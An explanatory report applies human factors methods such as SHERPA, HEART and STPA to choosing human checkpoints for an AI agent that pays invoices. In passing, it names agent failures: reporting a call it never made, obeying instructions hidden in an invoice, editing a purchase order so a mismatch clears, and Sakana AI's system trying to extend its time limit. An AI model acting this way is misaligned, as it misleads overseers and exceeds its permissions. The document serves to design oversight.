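That person needs the cues as well. A bank's approval screen that shows the payee, the account and the amount leaves out nearly everything in the table. A better screen would also show the previous account, the date of the request and the date the contact details were last edited.

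### Mapping constraints with cognitive work analysis

Jens Rasmussen and colleagues developed cognitive work analysis (CWA) in the 1980s at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. CTA describes how skilled people make particular decisions, whereas CWA, despite its similar name, maps the constraints within which any work has to take place. These include the purpose of the system, its physical and functional properties, the activities it has to support, the roles of the people involved, and their skills and knowledge. Instead of specifying a correct method, the analyst assumes that workers might take any course of action the constraints allow.

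For the invoice job, a CWA would start from the company's aims (to pay its debts and protect its money) and from what the bank's system, the purchasing system and the mailbox make possible. It could reveal actions outside the task tree, such as editing the purchase order. HTA and CTA are weaker at this because both begin with goals and decisions people already know about.

*Hierarchical task analysis vs. cognitive work analysis* (Salmon, Jenkins and colleagues, 2010) compares HTA and CWA analyses of software for planning military helicopter missions. The two methods produced entirely different analyses. The researchers judged them highly complementary and recommend applying both methods to the same system. A small company might hesitate to use both for one payment workflow, since CWA is a set of tools with no fixed procedure. For such a company, reviewing the agent's permissions may be enough.

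### Work as imagined and work as done

Written procedures, an obvious source for any of these analyses, are incomplete. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by counting how many floors of the downtown buildings were visible. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., pilots would not take off until after lunch. No operating manual would include such a rule. Hoffman adds that everyone who works in a complex organisation has such knowledge, and that much of it departs from what they are supposed to do.

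Human factors specialists therefore distinguish work as imagined, the job that procedures and managers describe, from work as done, the job that people carry out. In Human Reliability's *AI Agents and Human Performance*, the consultant Dominic Furniss recalls studying with Mark Sujan how automation might fit into intensive care. They found that nurses sometimes broke hospital rules by giving medication without a prescription when a patient needed the drug urgently and no doctor was available. The nurses considered the risk lower if the patient was already receiving the drug, if it was not very potent and if the nurse was experienced.

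A checkpoint built from the written rules would have blocked every dose until a doctor approved it. With no doctor available, the nurse would have had to delay the treatment or find a way around the system, and Furniss warns that the new workaround could be more dangerous than the old one. The researchers instead suggested that the nurse record the drug as unprescribed and the system immediately alert a doctor to review and authorise it. This design gives up control over the first dose, but the doctor could prevent a second one and the hospital would have a record.

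The nurses told the researchers that nobody could build this into the system. They were uncomfortable about management finding out, because they expected managers to enforce the ban more strictly instead of accommodating the practice.

HTA requires the analyst to check the draft tree with the stakeholders, and an accurate tree would expose the nurses who helped to draw it. Omitting the practice would protect them but lead to the checkpoint that blocks urgent treatment. The analyst could instead include the need and leave out the violation. "Treat an urgent patient when no doctor can be reached" is a legitimate goal, and the analyst can ask managers how staff should meet it without revealing what anyone does now. Managers may still guess the reason for the question, so the analyst should agree on confidentiality before the first interview.

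The managers might also have good reasons for the rule. Furniss is recalling the project from several years earlier, and gives no figures on how often nurses did this or what happened to the patients. Experienced staff can be wrong about which shortcuts are safe. The analyst has to assess the practice like any other subtask, by how likely it is to fail and how much harm a failure would do, and compare that with the harm of waiting for a doctor.

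Turning such a practice into an instruction for an agent is risky even if the practice is sound. The nurses' exception depended on conditions that the hospital had never written down. An agent told only that urgent medication may be given before it is prescribed could apply that rule to a potent drug the patient had never taken.

In the invoice job, the bookkeeper may routinely pay one small supplier before the delivery note arrives, because the supplier cannot afford to wait. An agent that follows the written rules would report a mismatch every month, and the bookkeeper would approve it each time. The bookkeeper may soon approve other mismatches just as quickly. If the analyst learns of the arrangement beforehand, the company can openly permit it up to a set amount and keep the alert for cases that need attention.

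### Errors that clerks do not make, and knowledge they do not mention

One objection to using CTA for agents is that a language model does not think as an expert does. A model may classify a forged request correctly without using any of the clerk's cues, or be given all of them and still get the answer wrong, so CTA cannot explain how the model reached its decision.

Cognitive task analysis can still describe what the decision requires. A clerk, a language model or a simple program handling a request from a hijacked mailbox needs evidence from outside that mailbox, because the forger may control everything inside it. The table's columns on difficult judgements, useful cues and sound strategies therefore transfer fairly well to an agent.

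The column of novice errors transfers badly to AI agents. Human Reliability describes an AI system that, when asked to find patterns in incident reports, returned hundreds of "glass-related" incidents that were just reports mentioning equipment with glass parts. A trainee would be unlikely to make that mistake. In the invoice job, an agent might report a telephone confirmation that never took place, or obey an instruction hidden in the text of an invoice. To fill in this column for an agent, the analyst needs the agent's trajectories and some deliberate tests.

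The simulation interview is a convenient way to test an agent. Militello and colleagues suggest giving experts and novices the same scenario to contrast their views, and a deployer could give it to the agent too. The comparison should rest on what the agent does, including which records it opens and whether it holds the payment. The agent's explanation is weaker evidence, because a model can give a sensible reason that did not influence its action.

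The second objection is that experts leave things out when they explain their work. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), a study of surgeons teaching an emergency procedure to open the airway, attributes their omissions to knowledge that has become automatic. With years of practice, people stop being aware of steps they once had to think about. In 2012, Clark, Pugh and colleagues compared three ways of getting surgeons to describe a complex procedure. Surgeons who simply recalled it left out almost 70% of the information a novice would need.

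CTA interviews captured more of the surgeons' actions and decisions than free recall did, which is a reason to use CTA instead of asking a clerk to write instructions for the agent. But Klein and MacGregor found the cues behind quick, recognition-based decisions especially hard to obtain, because experts are less conscious of them. Interviewing several experts helps, since one may mention what another forgets, but a cue that all of them use without noticing will be missing from the table. The 70% figure also comes from surgery, so office clerks may leave out more or less.

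These omissions affect who should review the agent's work. The table probably doesn't contain everything an experienced clerk knows, so a junior employee may not be able to check the work just by following it. This gives the company a reason to keep an experienced person on the decisions that depend most on recognition, such as judging whether a request is plausible.

### The reviewer's own task

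Experience of the original job may not be enough, because checking an agent's work is a different job with its own difficult judgements. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops with 12 people who had graded exams in psychology or computer science. The participants had 20 minutes to check the marks an AI system had given to two sets of 41 student answers, which left less than 15 seconds per answer.

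Most of them began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's, although the researchers had told them their role was to oversee the AI. All four groups concluded that this was inefficient. Participants reported feeling frustrated, bored or useless. One psychologist knew the task was oversight but fell back into old grading habits because the answers were laid out like an ordinary exam.

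After reflecting on this, the groups proposed checking only some of the answers. One strategy was to check unusual answers and those with zero or full marks, where participants expected the AI to do worse. Another was to check borderline cases, where a mark that was too low would make a student fail. The first is a way to find the most probable errors and the second the most serious ones, so a reviewer can end up checking different answers depending on the strategy. Some participants also mentioned choosing the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, which serves neither purpose.

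The participants wanted to understand their role and the AI's abilities and reasoning, to make a meaningful contribution, and to have contact with other reviewers and with the AI. When they then designed interfaces on paper, two groups left out an accept-or-reject decision for each answer and provided a single button to finish the whole task, so that reviewers would not feel obliged to regrade everything. This would be a poor choice for payments, because money could leave the company without anyone having decided on that particular transfer.

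Faas and colleagues studied how people approached and experienced the task, but did not report how many wrong marks participants caught. The participants were expert graders who were new to oversight and had almost no experience of using AI for grading, and their first instinct was to grade the work themselves. An invoice clerk promoted to reviewer might likewise start by matching all forty invoices again.

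In a CTA of the reviewer's job, the analyst would ask which cases deserve a closer look, what a wrong but convincing result looks like and when to distrust the agent. Hoffman's version of the knowledge audit includes a question that could be used almost unchanged, about times when the data or the equipment indicated one thing and the expert's own judgement another. ACTA is less useful for studying how information passes between the agent and the reviewer. Militello and colleagues dropped an interview about information flow in teams because many of the Navy's courses did not need it, and they recommended further work on such methods.

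Experts are harder to find, since few people have spent years reviewing the work of agents. *Understanding factors that influence unintentional insider threat* suggests a way to begin without them. The researchers used the critical decision method to interview people who had experienced a cyber breach. They acknowledged that nobody is an expert at falling for an attack, but reasoned that breaches happen while people are doing things they are otherwise good at. A company could interview its reviewers in the same way about payments they stopped and payments they wrongly approved, starting with what was on the screen at the time.

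## Which subtasks carry the most error risk

The p × c criterion gave a first idea of which parts of the invoice job need more analysis, but it used one probability and one cost for each subtask, and a subtask can fail in several ways. A payment can go to the wrong supplier or be for the wrong amount, and the two errors may differ in how often they happen, what they cost and whether anyone notices in time.

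SHERPA (the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach) is a method for listing such errors. David Embrey published it in 1986 for industries such as nuclear power and petrochemicals, and others have since applied it to vending machines, car radios and hospital procedures.

### How SHERPA works

The British defence research centre HFIDTC (2003) divides the method into eight steps. The analyst first draws an HTA, then classifies each subtask at the bottom of the tree as one of five types (step 2). Each type has its own error modes, and the analyst keeps those that are credible for that subtask (step 3). Deciding what is credible takes judgement, and Stanton and Baber consider the result realistic only if somebody who knows the work contributes to it (*Error by design*).

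| Type of subtask | Example from the invoice job | Error modes |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Submitting a payment | Too long or short; mistimed; in the wrong direction; too little or too much; misaligned; right action on the wrong object; wrong action on the right object; wrong action on the wrong object; omitted; incomplete |
| Checking | Comparing an invoice with an order | Omitted; incomplete; right check on the wrong object; wrong check on the right object; wrong check on the wrong object; mistimed |
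| Retrieval | Reading an account number | Information not obtained; wrong information obtained; retrieval incomplete |
| Communication | Calling a supplier | Information not communicated; wrong information communicated; communication incomplete |
| Selection | Choosing between two open orders | Omitted; wrong selection |

Some of the 24 modes fit work with hoses and valves better than office work, but an agent that enters a supplier's credit note as a bill has arguably acted in the wrong direction.

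In the remaining steps, the analyst adds details about each credible error. In HFIDTC's example, somebody setting a video recorder to tape a programme forgets to check its clock. The consequence is that the clock may be wrong (step 4). For recovery, the analyst looks for a later subtask that would reveal the error and here enters "none" (step 5). The probability is low if the error has never been known to happen, medium if it has happened before and high if it happens often (step 6). For criticality, the analyst answers yes or no using a definition of a serious incident set beforehand, and the missed clock check counts as critical (step 7). The remedy can be a change to equipment, training, procedures or the organisation, and here it is a clock that sets itself by radio (step 8).

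The probability scale fits new agents poorly because they have no history, so every error would count as "low". HFIDTC allows the analyst to ask an expert instead, but few people have long experience with any particular agent, so tests and trajectories are again the better source of probability estimates.

### The invoice job in a SHERPA table

The analyst has to split subtask 4.2, in which the agent confirms a change of bank details through a known contact, before classifying it. As a communication, it could fail because the agent never asks, gives the contact the wrong account number or leaves something out. None of these error modes covers calling the forger instead of the known contact. The agent makes that error when it looks up whom to call, which is a retrieval. The earlier breakdown stopped at 4.2 because the danger was already clear, but SHERPA requires one more level.

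The ratings below are illustrative, and "critical" means a likely loss of more than £10,000.

| Subtask | Error mode | Consequence | Recovery | Probability | Critical | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2 Match the invoice** (checking) | Incomplete: the agent compares totals but not quantities | The company pays for goods that never arrived | None before payment | Medium | No | Software compares every line |
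| **2 Match the invoice** (checking) | Right check on the wrong object: the agent uses an old order | A false match or a false mismatch | Subtask 3, but only for a false mismatch | Medium | No | Suppliers must quote the order number |
| **4.1 Read the request** (retrieval) | Wrong information: the agent misreads the new account number | A wrong number goes forward | 4.2.2, if the contact reads out the number | Medium | No | Suppliers enter the number in a form |
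| **4.2.1 Find the contact's number** (retrieval) | Wrong information: the agent takes the number from the request | The forger confirms the forged request | None | Medium | Yes | Software allows calls only to numbers on file |
| **4.2.2 Ask the contact** (communication) | Not communicated: the agent reports a call it never made | The forger's account goes on file | None | Low | Yes | A person makes the call |
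| **4.3 Write the new details** (action) | Right action on the wrong object: the agent edits a supplier with a similar name | Another supplier's money goes astray | That supplier complains | Low | No | The screen shows the old account before saving |
| **5 Schedule payment** (action) | Too much: the agent enters a wrong amount | The company overpays | Month-end comparison, if the supplier repays | Low | No | Software copies the amount from the matched invoice |

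The recovery column is the most useful one for placing checkpoints. Both critical errors are marked "none" there, so a person checking the work after subtask 4.2 would need evidence from outside the agent's own record to notice either error.

A checkpoint can also be error-prone. In *Predicting dispensing errors in community pharmacies* (Ashour, Phipps and Ashcroft, 2022), seven English pharmacists applied SHERPA to their own work and identified 88 potential errors. The pharmacist's final check of the medicines was the main opportunity to recover from these errors. But 28 of the 88 were errors in the final check itself, and almost none of those could be caught at a later step before the medicine reached the patient. The most common error mode overall was an omitted check. A deployer who adds a final review to the invoice job should therefore include it in the task tree and test it against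 the same error modes.

The pharmacists also proposed 35 remedies. Ashour and colleagues graded these on a scale from the US Veterans Affairs health system, which rates remedies higher the less they rely on people's behaviour. Only five were strong, and 16 were weak, such as training and reminder stickers. The researchers think the pharmacists may have suggested only what they could control. Someone who writes an agent's instructions may likewise add another line to the prompt, because the prompt is what they control, when changing the payment software would be more reliable.

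Because SHERPA examines a task one step at a time, it can overlook errors in the plan rules. *Quantitative and Qualitative Prediction of Human Error in Safety Assessments* (Embrey, 1992) describes a closely related method that covers four such errors. The worker may follow a faulty plan, use a sound plan in the wrong situation, start it too early or late, or carry it out in the wrong order. Embrey also applies the error modes at higher levels of the tree, because an analyst who looks only at the smallest steps can miss the omission of an entire task. For example, an agent that never recognises a request for a new account skips all of subtask 4.

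Embrey's method also includes an easily missed type of consequence, in which the task succeeds but causes harm elsewhere. For example, if an agent edits a purchase order to clear a mismatch with an invoice, the invoice gets paid on time, but the company loses its record of what it ordered.

### Ranking the errors

A deployer can compare errors from different subtasks by replacing the ratings with a probability and a cost for each error. The figures in this table are invented.

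| Error | p | c | p × c each time | Times a month | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong match between invoice and order | 0.03 | £40 | £1.20 | 40 | £48 |
| Forger's account goes on file | 0.02 | £20,000 | £400 | 0.5 | £200 |
| Wrong amount on a large payment | 0.005 | £3,000 | £15 | 4 | £60 |

The loss from a forged account is lower here than the £30,000 assumed earlier because it allows for money that the bank gets back.

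Of the three errors, the matching error is the most likely and costs the least. One large payment carries more than twelve times the risk of one match, but the agent matches forty invoices a month and makes only four large payments, so the monthly losses are close. With two large payments a month, matching would rank second. Embrey gives an industrial example of the same effect, in which an error with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would cause a major accident about every two years if workers performed the operation 5,000 times a year.

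The forged account stays in first place unless its probability is below 0.006, less than a third of the assumed value, in which case large payments would overtake it. An error of that size is quite possible when estimating the probability of something that happens every other month. Even the pharmacists, who do their job daily, gave different likelihoods for the same error depending on their own experience.

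They also struggled with criticality, because one extra paracetamol tablet per dose is minor for most patients but not for someone with liver disease. The harm from a wrong payment also depends on the amount, so large payments have their own row.

Some analysts measure risk with scores instead of money. Lavelle, White and colleagues (2020), in *Human reliability analysis of bronchoscope-assisted percutaneous dilatational tracheostomy*, studied a procedure for inserting a breathing tube through the neck. They scored each error's probability from 1 (below 1 in 1,000) to 4 (above 1 in 50) and its criticality from 1 to 3, then multiplied the two scores. By this measure, 18% of the 395 subgoals were high-risk.

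Such scores are quick to assign, but they compress large differences. If £40 counts as low criticality and £3,000 as medium, a wrong match would score 4 × 1 on this scale and a wrong large payment 2 × 2. Both would score 4, although the wrong match costs £1.20 on average and the wrong payment £15. Scores may be good enough to identify the worst few subtasks, but they are a weak basis for deciding how much to spend on each.

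### Screening for critical steps

A deployer with a long workflow may not have time to analyse every subtask, and chemical plants have the same problem. UK regulations on major accident hazards require these plants to identify critical tasks and examine where people could fail in them. Henderson and Hunter (2018), in *Developments in Human Factors Critical Task Reviews (HFCTR)*, draw on more than ten years of such reviews as consultants at Human Reliability.

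Henderson and Hunter argue that some steps are objectively more important than others, though they often hear that every step matters and that workers should take care with all of them. Some sites even require a signature for each action. When workers unload a ship, forgetting to remove a locking pin only causes a delay, because the loading arm won't move until the pin is out, but forgetting to check that a drain valve is closed could release the cargo. If the procedure marks both steps as critical, the marking no longer helps anyone decide where to concentrate. Asking people to approve every tool call an AI agent makes has the same effect.

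The simplest test is whether a step is related to a major accident, but in some tasks nearly every step is. Henderson and Hunter therefore suggest multiplying two scores:

screening score = hazard score × protection score

The hazard score is 1 if the step is related to a major accident and 0 if it is not. The protection score rises as the protection gets weaker. Suppose an operator must respond to an alarm that a storage tank is too full. If an automatic trip would stop the flow anyway, the step scores 1 × 1 = 1. If everything depends on the operator, it scores 1 × 2 = 2. Returning the paperwork to the tanker driver scores 0. The two consultants present this scoring as an option and did not formally use it in their own analyses at the time.

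For the invoice job, a company could add a protection score of 3 for steps with no safeguard against errors. Confirming a change of bank details would score 3. Choosing the account for a payment would score 1 if the bank's system pays only accounts on file, and writing the summary would score 0.

The low score for choosing the account depends on the supplier file being correct, and subtask 4 changes that file. Henderson and Hunter advise analysts to examine the protections that a low score like this relies on, including whether anyone has a reason to bypass them. They also note that the safety of a critical step often depends on earlier ones. Opening a pipeline, for example, is safe only if somebody has already isolated and depressurised it.

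### Putting numbers on human error

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of human factors that estimates how often people make errors. One of its most widely used methods is HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which Jerry Williams proposed in 1985. The analyst chooses the closest of nine general types of task, each with a basic error probability, and then adjusts this for conditions that make errors more likely:

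P = P₀ × [(E₁ − 1) × A₁ + 1] × [(E₂ − 1) × A₂ + 1] × …

P₀ is the basic probability for the type of task. Each E is the largest multiplier that a condition can apply to it. Each A is the analyst's judgement, between 0 and 1, of how much of that effect is present. If A is 0, the bracket equals 1, so the condition doesn't change the probability.

The Energy Institute's *Guidance on quantified human reliability analysis (QHRA)* (2012) includes an example from a railway loading bay, where a driver might move fuel wagons while a loading arm is still inside one of them. The driver cannot see the arm and relies on a colleague's radio message. The analyst treats the task as familiar and well practised, gives it a basic error probability of 0.0004, and finds four conditions that make an error more likely.

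| Condition | E | A | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time to notice and correct the error | 11 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Need to pass on information without loss | 5.5 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Incentive to use a riskier procedure | 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Other people set the pace | 1.06 | 0.8 | 1.048 |

Multiplying the four factors by 0.0004 gives about 0.014, which the Energy Institute rounds to 0.01. With 750 movements a year, the site should expect 7.5 incidents annually. HEART's range for the basic probability gives estimates from about two to 150 incidents a year.

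The site in the example had two incidents in five years, or 0.4 a year. Even the bottom of the estimated range is several times too high. The basic probability without any adjustment predicts 0.3 incidents a year, which is much closer. The example is not a fair test of HEART, because the Energy Institute put deliberate flaws in it for teaching. One flaw is that the analyst never explains why the lack of time counts for only half its full effect, when the damage happens as soon as the wagon moves. Correcting this would raise the estimate further. The guidance concludes that the manager could have skipped the analysis and looked at the incident record, which is good advice for a deployer whose agent has already been working for a year.

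Embrey thinks the emphasis on absolute numbers is largely misplaced, and that the main benefit of a formal analysis is finding where the risks come from. Leaving out one error or one chance of recovery can change an estimate tenfold. One published study of a storage tank estimated that a major release would happen about once in 30 years. Embrey shows that including one overlooked error, opening the wrong valve, could raise this to once in three years. Including an operator who notices the spill and stops it nine times out of ten would instead lower the original estimate to once in 300 years.

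### Why human error rates do not fit agents

HEART's multipliers are based on research on people. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, assessed some 25,000 papers and found 180 with usable error data. They kept 32 of the 38 original conditions unchanged, revised six and added two. A deployer could use these values to assess the risk of error by the bookkeeper who reviews payments, but they may not apply to the agent.

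In *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024) suggest that when people work with the help of AI, analysts could fit the AI into existing factors, such as the quality of the interface. But they warn that the standard values were not set with such systems in mind, and they would prefer new task types and factors. Their objection is even stronger when the AI carries out the step itself, for at least three reasons.

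Copies of a model share faults, so one copy may miss another's errors. Suppose a clerk misreads one account number in a hundred, and a second clerk with the same error rate checks the work. If their errors are independent, both will misread the same number about once in 10,000 times. Two copies of a model with that error rate may both misread the same blurred digit, so the chance that both fail could stay close to one in a hundred. Analysts call this dependence, and the Energy Institute warns in its guidance against ignoring it among people too. Dependence between agents can extend across companies, because a model that accepts a forged invoice at one firm may accept it at every firm that uses the model.

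An agent's errors can also depend on the wording of a request. Two emails that mean the same to a clerk may lead a model to act differently. HRA defines an error probability as the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities, which is informative only if the opportunities are reasonably alike. An error rate measured on ordinary invoices would therefore not predict what happens when a forger sends variations until one works.

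Error rates can change abruptly when the developer releases a new version of the model. Clerks' error rates change too, but usually more slowly and not all on the same day. Skogstad and colleagues point out that any analysis of an AI system's behaviour soon becomes outdated if the system learns and changes. A company can avoid some of this problem by staying on one version and repeating its tests before switching.

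Agents are easier to test than people. The Energy Institute suggests that sites without relevant data could generate their own with simulators, which is expensive with human operators. A deployer can give an agent the same forged request hundreds of times in a copy of the payment system, but the result is useful only if the test resembles the real work.

Some conditions that affect people have plausible counterparts in agents. The multipliers in this table apply only to people, and the last column lists hypotheses to test.

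| Condition | Largest effect on people | Possible counterpart in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar task | × 17 | Software or documents that were rare in the model's training |
| Too little time to correct an error | × 11 | A limit on time, steps or cost |
| Passing knowledge between tasks | × 5.5 | A handover to another agent, or a summary that replaces the start of a long run |
| Distraction or interruption | × 4 | Irrelevant text in the material the agent reads |
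| Inconsistent displays and procedures | × 3 | Instructions that contradict each other |
| Time of day | × 2.4 | None |
| Loss of sleep | × 1.2 per 24 hours | None |

A time limit may not make an agent hurry as it would a person. Sakana AI's system, for example, tried to extend its time limit. HEART also lists the lack of an obvious way to reverse an unintended action, which applies to agents as much as to people because it is a property of the bank's system.

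HEART's list has no entry for text that an attacker has written to mislead the reader, which may be the most important condition for an invoice agent. Another of the Energy Institute's examples shows how this kind of gap distorts an analysis. The analyst adjusts the estimate for stress, because the chosen method has data on stress, but ignores the missing labels on the valves.

### Extending SHERPA to AI

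The consultancy Human Reliability proposes extending SHERPA to work that people and AI share. The analyst first adds the AI to the task tree. In the consultancy's example, an operator checks a reading and adjusts a valve, and a supervisor approves the change. When an AI system monitors the reading and makes the adjustment, these three steps become seven. People have to review the recommendation, confirm or override it, watch the result and approve the log. They therefore have four steps instead of three, and each can fail.

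The analyst then considers three classes of failure:

- **AI-specific failures** include invented information, wrong calculations, bias from training data and misidentification. An AI may also narrow the options too early and then produce convincing but false support for its choice.
- **Human–AI interaction failures** include over-reliance, lapses in monitoring, loss of skill, confusion about what the AI is doing and failure to take over when it stops working. People may also find ways around its safeguards.
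- **System design failures** include designs based on work as imagined, and monitoring duties that nobody could perform.

These classes mix what goes wrong with why it goes wrong, which Henderson and Hunter separate into failure modes and failure mechanisms. If an agent reports a telephone call that it never made, the failure mode is an ordinary one, a communication that did not take place. The mechanism is that the agent invented the call, but a clerk could produce the same false record by lying. SHERPA's original modes may therefore cover more of an agent's errors than the new classes suggest.

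The mechanism behind an error matters when the analyst chooses a remedy. Training might help the clerk but not the agent. Henderson and Hunter add that a control that blocks the failure mode directly works whatever the mechanism. If the software does not save new bank details until a person has recorded the call, it makes no difference whether the agent invented a confirmation, misunderstood the instruction or followed one hidden in an email.

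Human Reliability also lists new performance factors, such as how well people can understand the AI's decisions, how often they have to intervene and how hard it is to take over. Nearly all of these affect the person working with the AI, so they are useful for analysing a reviewer's task but of little use for working out what makes the agent itself more likely to fail.

The proposal comes from a consultancy that sells SHERPA analyses, and it reports no test of the extended method. It is therefore unknown whether the three classes help analysts find errors they would otherwise miss.

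### STPA and unsafe control actions

SHERPA looks for errors in the steps of a task, so it can miss harm that arises when every step goes right. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error*, a 2021 review, concludes that research on individual error has been useful but that the field must now look at failures of whole systems. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is one method for doing this.

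An STPA begins with the losses that the organisation wants to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. The analyst then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback each controller receives. In the invoice job, the bookkeeper controls the agent, the agent sends commands to the bank's system, and messages come back the other way. For every command, the analyst considers four ways in which it could be unsafe:

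- Nobody gives the command when the system needs it.
- Somebody gives it when it causes danger.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or goes on too long.

Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe command could come about, for example because a controller has outdated information.

Suppose the agent schedules a payment on Monday for the following Friday, using the account on file. On Tuesday the supplier asks to use a new account, a known contact confirms the change, and the agent updates the file. On Wednesday the supplier closes the old account. The agent has done subtasks 4 and 5 correctly, and a SHERPA table that covers them one at a time would probably show no error. But Friday's payment will go to the closed account. An analyst using STPA would ask when changing bank details is unsafe, and would find that it is unsafe when a payment is already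 scheduled. The plan therefore needs a new rule that the agent checks all scheduled payments whenever an account changes.

STPA does not assign probabilities, so a deployer cannot use it to tell which unsafe command carries the most risk. The deployer could use it to find interactions missing from the task tree, then estimate p and c for them as for any other error. STPA also treats the reviewer as a controller, so the bookkeeper's instruction to stop a payment counts as a command, and it is unsafe if it reaches the bank after the money has gone.

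## How accurate and repeatable the analysts' predictions are

The SHERPA table for the invoice job lists the errors an analyst predicts an agent will make. Another analyst might have listed different errors, and the agent might make none of those in the table. Researchers have tested such predictions for vending machines and cockpits by comparing them with the errors people actually make.

### How researchers score predictions

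Most of these tests use signal detection, a framework for measuring how well somebody separates signals from noise. Here the signal is an error that occurs. A hit is an error that the analyst predicted and somebody made, and a miss is an error that somebody made but the analyst did not predict. A false alarm is a predicted error that nobody made. A correct rejection is a possible error that the analyst did not predict and nobody made.

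The table below gives one analyst's results from *Using SHERPA to Predict Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck*, a study by Harris, Stanton and colleagues. The analyst used SHERPA to predict the errors pilots make during an automatic landing.

| | Pilots reported the error | No pilot reported it |
|---|---|---|
| **Analyst predicted it** | 98 hits | 116 false alarms |
| **Analyst did not predict it** | 6 misses | 153 correct rejections |

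The analyst predicted 98 of the 104 errors that pilots reported, a hit rate of 94%. But the analyst also predicted 116 of the 269 errors that no pilot reported, a false alarm rate of 43%. The sensitivity index (SI) combines the two rates:

SI = ½ × [hits / (hits + misses) + 1 − false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections)]

This analyst's index is about 0.76. Perfect predictions would score 1. An analyst who predicted every possible error, or none, would score 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

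The index gives every error the same weight, so in the invoice job, an analyst who predicted a dozen harmless typing errors but missed the call to the forger could still score well. The score can also be high when many predictions are wrong. More than half of this analyst's 214 predictions were false alarms.

A high index is evidence of validity, which means that the predictions match what happens. Reliability means that the predictions are repeatable. Researchers measure it between analysts by giving several people the same task, and within one analyst by repeating the task some weeks later. An analyst who overlooks the forged telephone number every time is reliable but wrong. However, Stanton and Baber point out that a method whose results keep changing cannot be highly valid.

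### SHERPA on a vending machine and a flight deck

Stanton and Baber asked students to predict the errors people would make when buying a 24p chocolate bar with a 50p coin. All three groups of 36 students heard a two-hour lecture on human error and watched a video. One group then relied on that general knowledge. The other two had an hour of training, one in SHERPA and the other in TAFEI (Task Analysis for Error Identification), a method for finding errors in the way a device moves from one state to another. The researchers compared the predictions with nine types of error observed in 75 real purchases.

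Students who used either method predicted more of the nine errors than students who had no method. The SHERPA group correctly predicted the most errors, but it also had more false alarms than the TAFEI group. SHERPA prompts the analyst with up to ten error modes for a single action, and Stanton and Baber observe that novices, to be safe, include too many.

In a second experiment, 25 students repeated the SHERPA analysis on three occasions, and another 36 did the same with TAFEI. The correlations between occasions were moderate (0.4 to 0.6), which the researchers think may reflect the students' inexperience. An expert did better in earlier work on London Underground ticket machines, where observers saw nine of the 12 types of error the expert had predicted with SHERPA.

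Practice may mainly reduce false alarms, but the evidence is mixed. Harris and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Stanton and Stevenage in which false alarms fell over time while hits and misses hardly changed. Among their own analysts, both hits and false alarms rose at the second attempt.

Those analysts were eight graduate engineers, none of them an expert in human factors or aviation. After training on everyday tasks, they received an HTA of the landing with 22 subtasks, photographs of the controls and a demonstration on a flight simulator. They made their predictions twice, four weeks apart. Forty-six pilots who flew the aircraft filled in a questionnaire about errors they had made or knew a colleague had made. The most common error was turning the heading knob instead of the speed knob, which 78% of the pilots had done themselves.

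The engineers' average index was 0.68 at the first attempt and 0.71 at the second, and the correlation between attempts was about 0.7. At the first attempt, one engineer had 38 hits and another had 83, although they had the same training and task tree. The analyst in the table above had only 62 hits at the first attempt, with 76 false alarms. At each attempt, about 47% of all predictions were false alarms.

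Some of those false alarms may be real errors, because a sample of 46 pilots cannot show that an error never happens. The test could also have overlooked errors outside the HTA, because Harris and colleagues built the questionnaire partly from the same HTA they gave the engineers. They also drew on flights and interviews, and pilots could add errors of their own. An agent that edits a purchase order to remove a mismatch makes an error outside the HTA. If neither the analyst nor the person collecting the data thinks of such an error, it isn't counted as a miss.

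### The quality of the task tree

In both the vending machine and flight deck tests, participants received a finished HTA. A deployer analysing an agent's work usually has to draw up the HTA first, and there is some evidence that novices do this badly.

Annett describes a study by Patrick, Gregov and Halliday (2000), who taught a small group of students the main features of HTA, including the p × c criterion. The students then analysed how to make a cup of tea or paint a door. They performed poorly, particularly when constructing the hierarchy. In a second study, better training improved the analyses, but problems remained. A payment workflow is harder to analyse than making tea, because some of its most important goals are inactive in most months.

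Professionals also take shortcuts. Ainsworth and Marshall (1998) surveyed 30 task analyses from the defence industry. A third used no diagrams, and only half stated a stopping rule. Without one, a reader can't tell whether the analyst stopped breaking down a subtask because its risk was acceptable or because time ran out. Only a minority both reported recommendations and explained how the analysis had led to them. The most insightful analyses tended to come from the people with the most experience in human factors.

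Analysts rarely report tests of their recommendations, so Annett suggests that the best evidence for HTA may be its continued use for more than 30 years. Stanton and Baber reject popularity as evidence for a method because analysts may choose what they know. Their objection seems right here, since long use shows that practitioners find HTA helpful for organising their work, but a deployer needs to know whether checkpoints chosen with a task tree stop more errors than checkpoints chosen without one.

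### STPA and related methods

*Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) compared STPA with two other methods for analysing whole systems. In EAST-BL, analysts look for the effects of broken links in a team's work, and in Net-HARMS they include risks that emerge when other risks interact. Analysts identified the most risks with STPA. But for all three methods, both validity and consistency over time were weak to moderate, with no statistically significant differences between the methods.

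These results sound worse than SHERPA's, but part of the difference may come from the scoring. In a separate test of Net-HARMS, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021), *Testing the Reliability and Validity of Net-HARMS*, used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (H × CR − FA × M) / √[(H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M)]

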